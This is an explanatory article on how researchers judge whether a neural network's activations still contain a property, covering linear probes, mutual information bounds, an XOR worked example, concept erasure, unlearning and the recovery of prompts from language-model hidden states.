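# What it means for a neural network representation to still contain a piece of information

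## The question and the tools needed to ask it

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Researchers often say that these numbers "contain" or "encode" some fact about the input, such as that a word is a noun or that a photograph shows a cat. They also say that such a fact is gone from other layers or other networks. Checking either claim requires a measurement, because nobody can tell just by looking at the numbers, and researchers disagree about which measurement to use.

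The question comes up most often in three situations, one of which is comparing layers at different depths. A network that classifies photographs discards much of the information in the pixels on the way to a label. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine such networks. In seven of them, among layers whose filters span more than one position, a linear decoder recovered nearly all the variance of the input at the first such layer and only 10% to 40% at the last. The label, by contrast, becomes easier to decode with depth. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained simple classifiers on the activations at successive depths of the image network ResNet-50. The classifiers' error in naming the object fell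 from 99% at the pixels to 31% at the deepest block.

Researchers also remove properties on purpose. To stop a system from using a person's gender, they may edit its activations until a classifier can no longer predict gender from them. This procedure is called concept erasure. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that does this with the smallest possible change to the activations, and applies it to gender in the language model BERT. Its guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so the activations may still contain information about gender that another kind of classifier could find.

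Changes to the network itself raise the same doubt. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tried several unlearning methods to remove one of an image classifier's ten classes. With two of the methods, accuracy on that class fell from 94% to zero, yet a new linear classifier trained on the last layer's activations still recognised it about 92% of the time. They conclude that the information survived. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) found the reverse after compressing a language model until each weight in its linear layers could take only three values. A linear classifier answered four-way exam questions correctly 43.76% of the time using the original model's activations, but 26.19% of the time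 using the compressed model's, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that the specialist knowledge is largely absent, and not merely hidden behind a faulty output. Both papers infer what the activations contain from a classifier's score, and whether that inference is sound depends on what the score measures.

### Probes and their scores

A representation R is the vector of activations that a network computes for an input at a given layer. A property Z is a piece of information about the input, such as a word's part of speech. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure that most of this research follows. The researcher freezes the weights of a trained network, runs inputs labelled for Z through it, and stores the representation of each. The researcher then trains a separate model, called a probe, to predict Z from R. For example, the network might judge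 whether a text is favourable, and the probe might be trained to identify verbs from the network's activations, although identifying verbs is not part of the network's own task.

The commonest kind is the linear probe. It computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible label, then applies a softmax, which exponentiates the sums and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities:

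q(z | r) = softmax(Wr + b)

Training adjusts only the weights W and the offsets b.

A probe can score well on the examples it was trained on by fitting chance patterns in them. Malik and colleagues' model has 1,024 activations per position at its final layer, so a four-way linear probe on that layer has 4,100 adjustable numbers, which is a lot for the 8,000 questions they trained it on. Researchers therefore fit the probe on a training set and score it on a separate test set, in this case 14,042 other questions.

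Researchers usually score a probe by its accuracy or its cross-entropy. Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the probe gives the true label the highest probability. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q over the examples, where q is the probability the probe gave to the true label. A q of 0.5 adds 1 bit to the sum being averaged, 0.9 adds 0.15 bits, and 0.01 adds 6.6 bits, so cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The unit is the bit because, as Voita and Titov (2020) explain in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, cross-entropy is the average number of bits per label that a sender needs to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations and the same probe.

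Researchers tend to train probes on cross-entropy and report accuracy. Cross-entropy changes smoothly with the weights, and for a linear probe the training problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Accuracy changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise directly. Alain and Bengio, for instance, minimised cross-entropy and mostly reported classification error. This is usually harmless, but the two scores can lead to different conclusions about whether a probe has found anything.

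Either score should be compared with chance, the score of a predictor that ignores the representation. Even then, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough, and high accuracy does not show that the network depends on the information.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory offers a definition of "contains" that mentions no probe. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable:

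H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over the possible values of Z. A property with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with four has 2 bits. If nine in ten examples share one of two labels, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because there is less uncertainty about the label. Entropy is also the lowest cross-entropy a predictor can achieve without using the representation, so it serves as the chance level in bits.

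The conditional entropy H(Z | R) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once R is known. Mutual information is the difference:

I(Z;R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

The mutual information between a representation R and a label Z is zero when knowing R doesn't change the probability of any label, and it equals the entropy H(Z) when R determines Z. The definition doesn't limit the method used to compute Z from R.

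To compute mutual information exactly one would need the true probability of each label given each representation, which nobody has. A probe supplies an estimate of those probabilities. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how the estimate relates to the real quantity. The probe's cross-entropy equals H(Z | R) plus a penalty for the distance between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, and that penalty is never negative. It follows that

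H(Z) − (cross-entropy of the probe) ≤ I(Z;R)

The left-hand side is the probe's gain in bits over chance. Apart from sampling error in the test set, it is a lower bound on the mutual information. A gain of 0.6 bits therefore means that the mutual information is at least 0.6 bits, but it could be any amount if the gain is zero.

One theorem about mutual information matters more than any other for this subject. The data processing inequality holds that no computation on a variable can raise its mutual information with another variable. For any function t,

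I(Z; t(R)) ≤ I(Z;R)

Each layer of a network is computed from the one before, so a deeper layer can never have more mutual information with the label than a shallower layer or the pixels. Whether a photograph shows a lion, for example, is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already contain all of it that any layer can have. Alain and Bengio recognized that this seemed to conflict with their own result, in which linear probes predicted labels better at almost every successive layer. The two are compatible because a linear probe establishes only a lower bound on the mutual information, and that bound rose while the mutual information itself stayed level or fell. Alain and Bengio concluded that networks are about computationally useful representations, not information content in the information-theoretic sense.

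### Four clusters and three answers

A small example shows how much the criteria can differ. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, r₁ and r₂, and is equally likely to fall into any of four tight clusters, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Let Z indicate whether the two coordinates have the same sign. For instance, the first coordinate might record whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the second might record the same for the verb. Z would then indicate whether the subject and verb agree. This pattern is known as exclusive or (XOR).

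Mutual information is quick to work out. Two of the four clusters are "same" and two are "different", so

H(Z) = −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit

Anyone who knows the cluster knows Z, so H(Z | R) = 0 and

I(Z;R) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

That is all the information there is about Z, and neither coordinate alone contains any of it. If r₁ is 1, r₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the uncertainty about Z is still a full bit. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats XOR as the standard example of information that two variables carry together but neither carries alone.

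Now train a linear probe on the same representation by cross-entropy. With two labels the softmax reduces to a single score, s = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + b, and the probability of "same" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A "same" point then costs log₂(1 + e^(−s)) bits and a "different" point log₂(1 + e^s). The two "same" clusters lie at opposite corners, with scores w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b. The weights cancel and the average score is b. The two "different" clusters have scores w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b, and these average to b as well. Both cost curves are convex, which means that the average cost at two scores is never below the cost at the average score. So

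average cost ≥ ½ log₂(1 + e^(−b)) + ½ log₂(1 + e^b) ≥ 1 bit

and the cost comes down to exactly 1 bit only when w₁, w₂ and b are all zero. The best linear probe therefore ignores its input, gives every point a 50% chance of being "same", and gains 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Any other weights do worse. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = 0, for instance, the average cost is 1.31 bits. *LEACE* proves the general rule: if the average representation is the same for every label, as it is here at (0, 0), no linear predictor can beat a constant one under cross-entropy or any other convex loss, a condition known as linear guardedness.

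Finally, we can draw a line by hand, without training. We call a point "same" if r₁ + r₂ is greater than 1, which cuts off the top right corner, and "different" otherwise. The last column of the table gives the loss in bits when r₁ + r₂ − 1 is the score s in the formula above.

| Cluster | True Z | r₁ + r₂ − 1 | Label from the line | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | same | 1 | same, right | 0.45 |
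| (1, −1) | different | −1 | different, right | 0.45 |
| (−1, 1) | different | −1 | different, right | 0.45 |
| (−1, −1) | same | −3 | different, wrong | 4.40 |

A line can classify three of the four clusters correctly, an accuracy of 75% against a chance level of 50%. No line can classify all four correctly. The two "same" scores would both have to be positive, and they add up to 2b, so b would have to be positive. But the two "different" scores would both have to be negative, and they also add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (Seilkhan and Taizhanov, 2026) gives the same argument for corners at 0 and 1.

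The table also shows how 75% accuracy and a gain of zero can both be correct. The line's average loss is 1.44 bits, worse than the 1 bit from giving each label 50% probability, because the line puts 95% probability on the wrong label at the last corner. Training by cross-entropy would pull the weights back towards zero and discard the line. The line's predictions still carry 0.31 bits of mutual information with Z, because "same" determines Z and "different" leaves two-to-one odds. A linear probe cannot express those odds, since its score would have to be equal at three of the corners and different at the fourth, and a linear score that is equal at three corners is equal at all four.

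Seilkhan and Taizhanov tested the case on data, with 100 slightly scattered points around each corner and a fifth of them held back for testing. Logistic regression, which is the linear probe for two labels, reached a test accuracy of 71.3% and a cross-entropy of 0.696, where chance is 0.693 in natural logarithms. The same classifier is thus 21 percentage points above chance in accuracy but slightly worse than chance in cross-entropy. This is probably because weights very close to zero still define a line, and accuracy depends only on which side of it a point falls. Seilkhan and Taizhanov describe the linear model as near chance level, which fits its cross-entropy but not its accuracy. A network with four hidden units classified every test point correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.016.

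So the four clusters contain all of Z, none of it, or enough to beat guessing by 25 points, depending on which of three criteria we apply, and researchers use all three. They have taken five main positions on which criterion should count. Pimentel and colleagues equate what a representation encodes about a property with the mutual information between them, so any amount above zero counts as presence, however complicated the encoding. Many probing studies in the line of Alain and Bengio count a property as present when a linear probe can predict it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines the amount of information relative to a stated set of predictors and calls it V-information. Voita and Titov combine how hard the probe is to learn with how large its errors are, which makes presence a matter of degree. The most demanding position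 counts only information that has a causal effect on the network's later computation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates this criterion from the question of whether information is in a usable format.

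## Present if mutual information is above zero

Pimentel and colleagues count a property as absent only when I(Z;R) is exactly zero. This rule is attractive because zero mutual information guarantees that no classifier can learn anything about the property from the representation. When I(Z;R) = 0, the two are statistically independent, and by the data processing inequality, any function of the representation is also independent of the property. That includes the guesses of any classifier, however large. Conversely, if I(Z;R) is above zero, a predictor that gives each label its true probability p(z | r) has a cross-entropy of H(Z | R), which is below H(Z), so at least one predictor does better than chance. A company that stores activations can therefore promise that nobody will ever learn anything about a user's gender from them only if the mutual information is zero. Showing that every linear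 probe fails is not enough, because a nonlinear probe may still succeed, as a network with four hidden units did on the XOR clusters.

Mutual information is also unchanged by any invertible recoding of the representation. The data processing inequality gives I(Z;t(R)) ≤ I(Z;R) for any function t. If t is invertible, its inverse recovers R from t(R), so I(Z;R) ≤ I(Z;t(R)) also holds and the two are equal. For example, take the four XOR clusters and replace r₂ with the product r₁r₂. The new coordinate is 1 for "same" and −1 for "different", so a linear probe that gained nothing before now predicts Z perfectly, but the mutual information is 1 bit in both versions. This is an advantage of the measure if "contains" should not depend on a choice of coordinates, and a drawback if the aim is to learn what the next layer can easily do with the activations.

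### Why the strongest probe gives the best estimate

The lower bound from the previous section takes only a few lines to derive. Let p(z | r) be the true probability of a label and q(z | r) the probe's. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm gives

H(Z | R) = −E[log₂ p(z | r)] = −E[log₂ q(z | r)] − E[log₂ (p(z | r) / q(z | r))]

The first term on the right is the probe's cross-entropy. The expectation in the second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, written D below. It is never negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x,

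−D = E[log₂ (q / p)] ≤ E[q / p − 1] / ln 2 ≤ 0

because the probe's probabilities for each representation sum to 1. Subtracting H(Z | R) from H(Z) then gives

I(Z;R) = H(Z) − (cross-entropy of the probe) + D ≥ H(Z) − (cross-entropy of the probe)

The smaller D is, the closer the bound is to the true mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. This went against the usual advice to keep probes simple so that a high score reflects the representation and not the probe's own learning. John Hewitt and Percy Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict tags from R only if R carries information about tags.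 They object on the same grounds to controls that penalise a probe for memorising. The argument holds only for scores on a held-out test set.

### Part-of-speech tags in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues applied the method to multilingual BERT, a language model trained on text in many languages, with a word's part of speech as the property. For each estimate, they trained 50 multi-layer networks as probes, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on a validation set, and reported its cross-entropy on a test set. They did the same with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The difference between the two results shows how much BERT's use of context adds. All figures except the number of training words are in bits, and the gains were calculated from unrounded values.

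| Language | Training words | H(Z) | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 |
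| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

In English, BERT's vector removes at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about a word's part-of-speech tag, and the fastText vector removes at least 3.22. Most words have only one likely part of speech, so context adds little. Context adds more when the task is to name the grammatical relation between two words. BERT's estimated gain over fastText on that task is positive in all eleven languages, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English.

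The negative gains in the table cannot be true values. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two words in context ever receive the same BERT vector. The vector then identifies the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so the fastText vector is a function of the BERT vector and cannot carry more information about anything. But both columns are cross-entropies, each too high by its own probe's D:

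estimated gain = true gain + D(fastText) − D(BERT)

The estimate is negative when the BERT probe's error in approximating the true probabilities outweighs the other terms. For Turkish, we can calculate a minimum for this error. Apart from sampling error, the true uncertainty given BERT is at most the 0.23 bits left by fastText, so at least 0.13 of the 0.36 bits in the BERT column are due to the probe's error. The fastText probe, rather than the BERT probe, therefore gives the best available lower bound on the information in BERT's Turkish vectors.

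Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to the difficulty of learning the mapping from a finite training set. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, since Finnish has a negative gain despite having over fifty times as many training words as Marathi, though Marathi's test set of 412 words makes its figure unreliable. Their second baseline, one-hot vectors, shows the same problem more clearly. A one-hot vector is a list of zeros with a single 1 that identifies the word exactly, so it must carry at least as much information as fastText. Yet the probes left more uncertainty with one-hot vectors than with fastText in every language, with 0.64 bits against 0.39 in English and 0.88 against 0.23 in Turkish. Differences of this size between probes come entirely from how easily a probe can learn from each format.

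### Why the answer is the same for every layer

The assumption that BERT never repeats a vector has a consequence that undermines the whole programme, as Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out. If different sentences always get different vectors, the map from sentences to vectors is injective and has an inverse. Write S for the sentence. The data processing inequality, applied once to BERT and once to its inverse, gives

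I(Z;S) ≥ I(Z;BERT(S)) ≥ I(Z;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(Z;S)

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too. The representation therefore contains as much information about syntax as the sentence does, for any notion of syntax, and no probe is needed to show this. With perfect probes, BERT's gain over fastText would measure only how much information a sentence adds about a word's part of speech beyond the word itself, which is a property of the language, not of BERT.

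Pimentel and colleagues supported their assumption with an informal argument. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share exactly the same vector. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most chatbots, in which each position depends only on the tokens (words or pieces of words) up to that point. The proof doesn't cover BERT, in which each position also depends on later tokens. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, real-analytic activation functions (a kind of smooth function), random initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, with probability one, any two different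 prompts produce different activations at the last token.

The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the network's weights. Every component of the network is real-analytic, so this function is too, which means it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, as a curve has no area in a plane. One example of weights that separate the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ at the last token, weights that pass that token's embedding through separate them. If they differ only earlier, an attention head, a component that copies information between positions, can be set to copy the token at the first difference. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same vector. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weight space but, except on another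 set of measure zero, cannot flatten it, so the probability is still zero after training. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the result holds for all of them at once.

To check the theorem on real models, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were within one millionth of each other, and found no collisions. The closest two vectors in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart. The researchers also appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors, and found no collisions among the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from hidden states to the model's next-token probabilities. By the mutual information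 criterion, even these probabilities therefore contain everything about the prompt.

This is a serious problem for the criterion when the input is text. The theorem holds at initialisation, so by this criterion a network with random weights contains as much information about grammar as a trained one. Comparing layers would also show no difference. Concept erasure usually removes no information by this criterion either, because deleting one direction from the activations makes the vectors of two prompts identical only if they differed only along that direction. Pimentel and colleagues accepted the conclusion and recommended studying how easily a reader can extract the information, which two of the other four positions try to make precise.

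### Recovering the text in practice

Injectivity guarantees that an inverse exists but not that anyone can compute it. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm, SIPIT, that computes the inverse when the activations at every position are available. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT feeds candidate tokens to the model until one reproduces that vector. It then fixes this token and repeats the search at each later position. For T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, it needs at most T × |V| trials, and it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try early. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds, compared with over an hour when trying candidates in random order.

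*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) examined where such a search goes wrong. Its method adjusts a continuous stand-in for the unknown token until the model's activations match, then tests the nearest real tokens. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly when it tested up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps. Most failures involved common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie so close to others that a small error can lead to the wrong token. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the methods, so the errors came from the search, not from information missing in the activations.

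Both methods need the model's weights and the activations at all positions. A naive search for a 20-token GPT-2 prompt using only the last vector would have about 10⁹⁴ possibilities to check, compared with about a million for SIPIT. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering text from the last vector alone to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained a decoder to regenerate the text from the last token's vector. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the decoder got 35% of the tokens right on 16-token inputs but only 5% on 512-token inputs. The decoder may be partly responsible for the low accuracy, but the same procedure recovered 33.5% of 512 tokens from a small transformer that Badger had trained to regenerate its input. It recovered 5.0% from a similar transformer trained to predict the next token and 4.7%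 from an untrained one.

Badger concludes that language models retain "not very much" of their input. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their theorem that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". Both are describing the same kind of vector. Badger grants that language models are almost certainly injective on any finite dataset, but he calls a model invertible in the useful sense only if the inverse can be found with feasible computation, which he sets at about 24 hours on one H100 processor. On the mutual information view, Badger's vectors contain all 512 tokens. This use of "contain" is defensible, but it doesn't explain why one of his networks yielded nearly seven times as many tokens as another.

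### Where networks do lose information

A network loses information about Z when inputs that differ in Z end up with the same representation, or with representations that noise makes hard to tell apart. Transformers contain many operations, such as normalisation, that can map different vectors to the same output. They still lose nothing from text, because prompts produce only finitely many vectors and these remain distinct.

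Pooling, which replaces several activations with their average or maximum, can lose information about one property and keep it about another. Averaging the two coordinates of the XOR clusters gives 1, 0, 0 and −1. The average still determines whether the signs agree, so that full bit of information remains. But the two clusters whose signs differ now coincide, so the information about whether r₁ is positive falls from 1 bit to half a bit.

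A many-to-one operation can lose more information when its inputs are continuous, because it merges whole ranges of values. For example, the common activation function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Suppose an input X follows a standard normal distribution and Z records whether X is more than 1 away from zero. The input contains 0.90 bits of information about Z. ReLU leaves the positive half of the distribution unchanged but makes all negative inputs indistinguishable, so 0.45 bits remain.

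Rounding matters too, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) looked for collisions among up to 100,000 texts in Llama and Qwen models. He found none with ordinary activations or those rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number in the deepest layers with activations rounded to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues saw no collisions in models with 4-bit weights. These results are compatible because rounding the weights only changes which function the network computes, while rounding the activations can make different activations identical. Von Strauss also notes that the guarantee about training does not cover common practices such as clipping gradients or updating weights in low precision.

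On real hardware, the theorem must fail for some long prompts because the last vector holds a fixed number of bits. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per position, usually stored at 16 bits each, for a total of 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so the last vector can distinguish all possible prompts only up to a length of roughly 3,900 tokens. The model accepts about 130,000 tokens, so some longer prompts must share a vector. The activations at all positions together don't have this limit, since each extra token adds another 65,536 bits.

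Under this criterion, adding Gaussian noise to a representation does not remove the information it contains. The noise blurs two different distributions without making them identical, so mutual information that was above zero stays above zero. The information can still become hard to recover. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) added Gaussian noise to one layer's activations and let an attacker who knew the noise distribution try to pick out the original prompt from a large set. Strong enough noise defeated the attacks Bell tried, but none of the 1,536 noise settings gave both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness.

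### Infinite information and the choice of bins

For continuous inputs, the mutual information between the input and a layer is usually infinite. A real number has infinitely many binary digits, and a deterministic network with a strictly increasing activation function preserves them all. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) proves this for such networks, and shows that for discrete inputs the mutual information equals the entropy of the input for almost all weights. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is 12 bits in every layer, before and after training. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) traces both results to a deterministic network's ability to encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of the activations. The information about a property with finitely many labels cannot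 exceed the property's entropy, H(Z), so it is never infinite, but in these networks it is also the same in every layer, before and after training.

In a well-known theory of deep learning, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that the information between layers and input rises early in training and then falls, and they credited this "compression" for the network's success on new data. They measured it by sorting each activation into one of 30 bins. In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the fall in networks that use the activation function tanh, which flattens out towards −1 and 1, but not in ReLU networks. They explain the fall using a single neuron. As its weight grows, tanh pushes almost every input into the two outermost bins, and the measured information drops to about 1 bit, even though tanh is invertible and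 loses no information. The bins are not part of the network, and changing them changes the measured information. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned measure tracks how tightly the activations cluster.

Their remedy is to add noise to the network itself, during both training and use. A little noise barely affects performance. An image classifier made about 50 errors with or without noise of standard deviation 0.05. With the noise, mutual information is finite and changes as the network learns. It also depends on the noise level and the scale of the activations, so doubling every activation before the noise is added raises it. The noise therefore makes the measure informative but removes its invariance to recoding, which was half of the case for using it.

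### What samples can establish

Estimating mutual information has limits even when the quantity is well behaved. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove that if a method computes a lower bound from N samples, and the bound is correct with 99% confidence for any distribution, it will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The reason resembles the birthday paradox. If N draws are all different, they could come from an unlimited number of values or from a set of only a few dozen times N², and there is no way to tell which from the sample. A valid bound has to allow for the smaller set, whose entropy is only about 2 ln N plus a constant.

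With a million samples, the ceiling is 47 bits. That is too low to certify how much information a vector contains about a whole prompt, since even 20 random tokens have over 300 bits of entropy. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit in terms of the number of samples, which must grow exponentially with the mutual information. The 3.61 bits for part-of-speech tags are below the ceiling even with 50 samples, so this theorem doesn't cast doubt on the estimates for BERT.

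McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating large values of mutual information as a difference between two cross-entropies, which avoids the ceiling but gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. The estimated gain of BERT over fastText is the same kind of difference, and some of its values are negative, an example of the errors that can occur without a guarantee. Later estimators have not solved the problem. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) finds that no estimator is best in every case and that methods based on nearest neighbours fail on raw high-dimensional data. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) gets usable results from about 10,000 images of 784 pixels, but only by assuming that a few hidden dimensions account for the dependence.

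A finite sample of activations cannot show that information is absent without some assumption about how simple the rule relating vectors to labels must be. Nearly every vector in the sample occurs once, with one label. If the labels look random, they may be independent of the vectors, in which case the mutual information is zero. But they may also follow a rule so irregular that no probe has found it, in which case the mutual information is H(Z), the full entropy of the labels.

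## Present if a linear probe can read it

Mutual information does not measure how hard a property is to read from the activations. Alain and Bengio consider that difficulty the main issue. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the image data as hexadecimal digits. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time to escape only by seeing the picture.

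They argue that because an image classifier ends in a linear layer, its earlier layers have to turn pixels into activations from which weighted sums can tell the labels apart. Researchers call such labels linearly separable. Training directly pushes for separability only at the last layer, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. A linear probe on an intermediate layer therefore measures how far the network has separated the labels by that point.

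In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from each block to the next, with one exception. Some of the fall could be because the later probes were larger. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over all image positions, which gave the probes 256 inputs at the first blocks and 2,048 at the last. But the error also fell across blocks with the same number of channels, for example from 77% to 51% over the six blocks with 1,024. The probes also helped find faults. In a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half, they showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers, although the network as a whole was learning.

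For other properties, probe scores often follow a different pattern across layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes for sentiment in language models do best in the middle layers and worse towards the end, while scores for time and place level off about halfway through the layers. It also notes that the proofs that training favours linear structure cover only the last layer.

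Neuroscientists apply the same criterion to the brain. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, consider all the images that one face can produce as its pose, size and lighting vary. These form a curved surface in the space of retinal activity, which has about a million dimensions. The surfaces of two faces don't cross, but they are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together, so no flat boundary separates them. The retina "implicitly contains" the identity of the face, but in a format that a linear classifier can't read. DiCarlo and Cox favour linear classifiers as a test of format because a single neuron could plausibly do the same job, with a weighted sum over its synapses and a threshold.

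In one experiment, linear classifiers identified an object's category from about 200 neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, despite changes in the object's position and size. Nonlinear classifiers did little better. The same classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population from V1, an early stage, so the format of the activity explains the success, not the classifiers. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* uses the field's usual terms and describes linear decoding as a measure of how explicitly a population encodes a feature.

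### Rising scores and falling information

A linear probe's gain in bits can rise with depth, even though the mutual information cannot, because the probe's own error D can shrink by more than the information does. For example, a layer that computed only |r₁ + r₂| from the four XOR clusters would raise the gain from 0 bits to 1 while discarding 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the cluster.

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, relate D to the gap between the two labels. Suppose the labels are equally common, and some linear function of the activations is above 0 for every example of one label and below −d for every example of the other. A probe can use twice the distance from the midpoint as its score, which gives the true label odds of at least e^d to 1. Its cross-entropy is then

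cross-entropy ≤ ln(1 + e^(−d)) < e^(−d) nats

With a margin of d = 3, the probe misses at most 0.07 bits of the 1 bit available. Choi and colleagues propose this margin as a measure of how good a representation is. But doubling the probe's weights doubles d, so the margin distinguishes between separable representations only if something keeps the weights small, such as a penalty or a short training run.

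Choi and colleagues tested the explanation on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers. When the task was to identify which of 76 words a recording contained, the linear probe's gain peaked in the middle layers. They then used the rest of the network as the probe, retraining every layer above the one under study, and got a higher estimate throughout. A probe with one hidden layer gave estimates in between. The later layers had therefore kept information about the words in a form that a linear probe could not fully read. The peak also depended on the task. It was absent for phonemes and shrank when the researchers dropped the rarer words.

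Accuracy curves are an even rougher guide. In the early layers, the retrained network was slightly less accurate than the linear probe, even though its estimate in bits was higher. Choi and colleagues derive limits on how far accuracy and the estimate in bits can diverge. With two equally common labels, a probe that is right 90% of the time and never gives the true label a probability below 1% could have a gain anywhere from −0.56 to 0.9 bits.

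### Random features are often enough

The case for linear probes becomes weaker if a network that has learned nothing can pass the test. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove that for a broad class of properties it can, provided it has enough activations. Let ψ(x; ω) be a feature of the input x with random weights ω, never larger than K in size. Suppose each of k properties is a weighted average over all possible features of this kind:

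z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(x; ω)]

Here β(ω) is the weight on each feature, and its mean square is at most B². A network with d random features can approximate this average using the features it has:

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σ β(ωᵢ) ψ(x; ωᵢ)

This is a weighted sum of activations, which is exactly what a linear probe computes. Like the error of an opinion poll, its error shrinks as the sample grows. The expected squared error over all k properties is at most kK²B²/d. By Markov's inequality, the squared error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

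d ≥ kK²B² / (εδ)

The theorem shows that a good probe exists, but it doesn't give the number of examples a researcher would need to find it. B can also be very large for an irregular property, so the required width could far exceed that of real networks.

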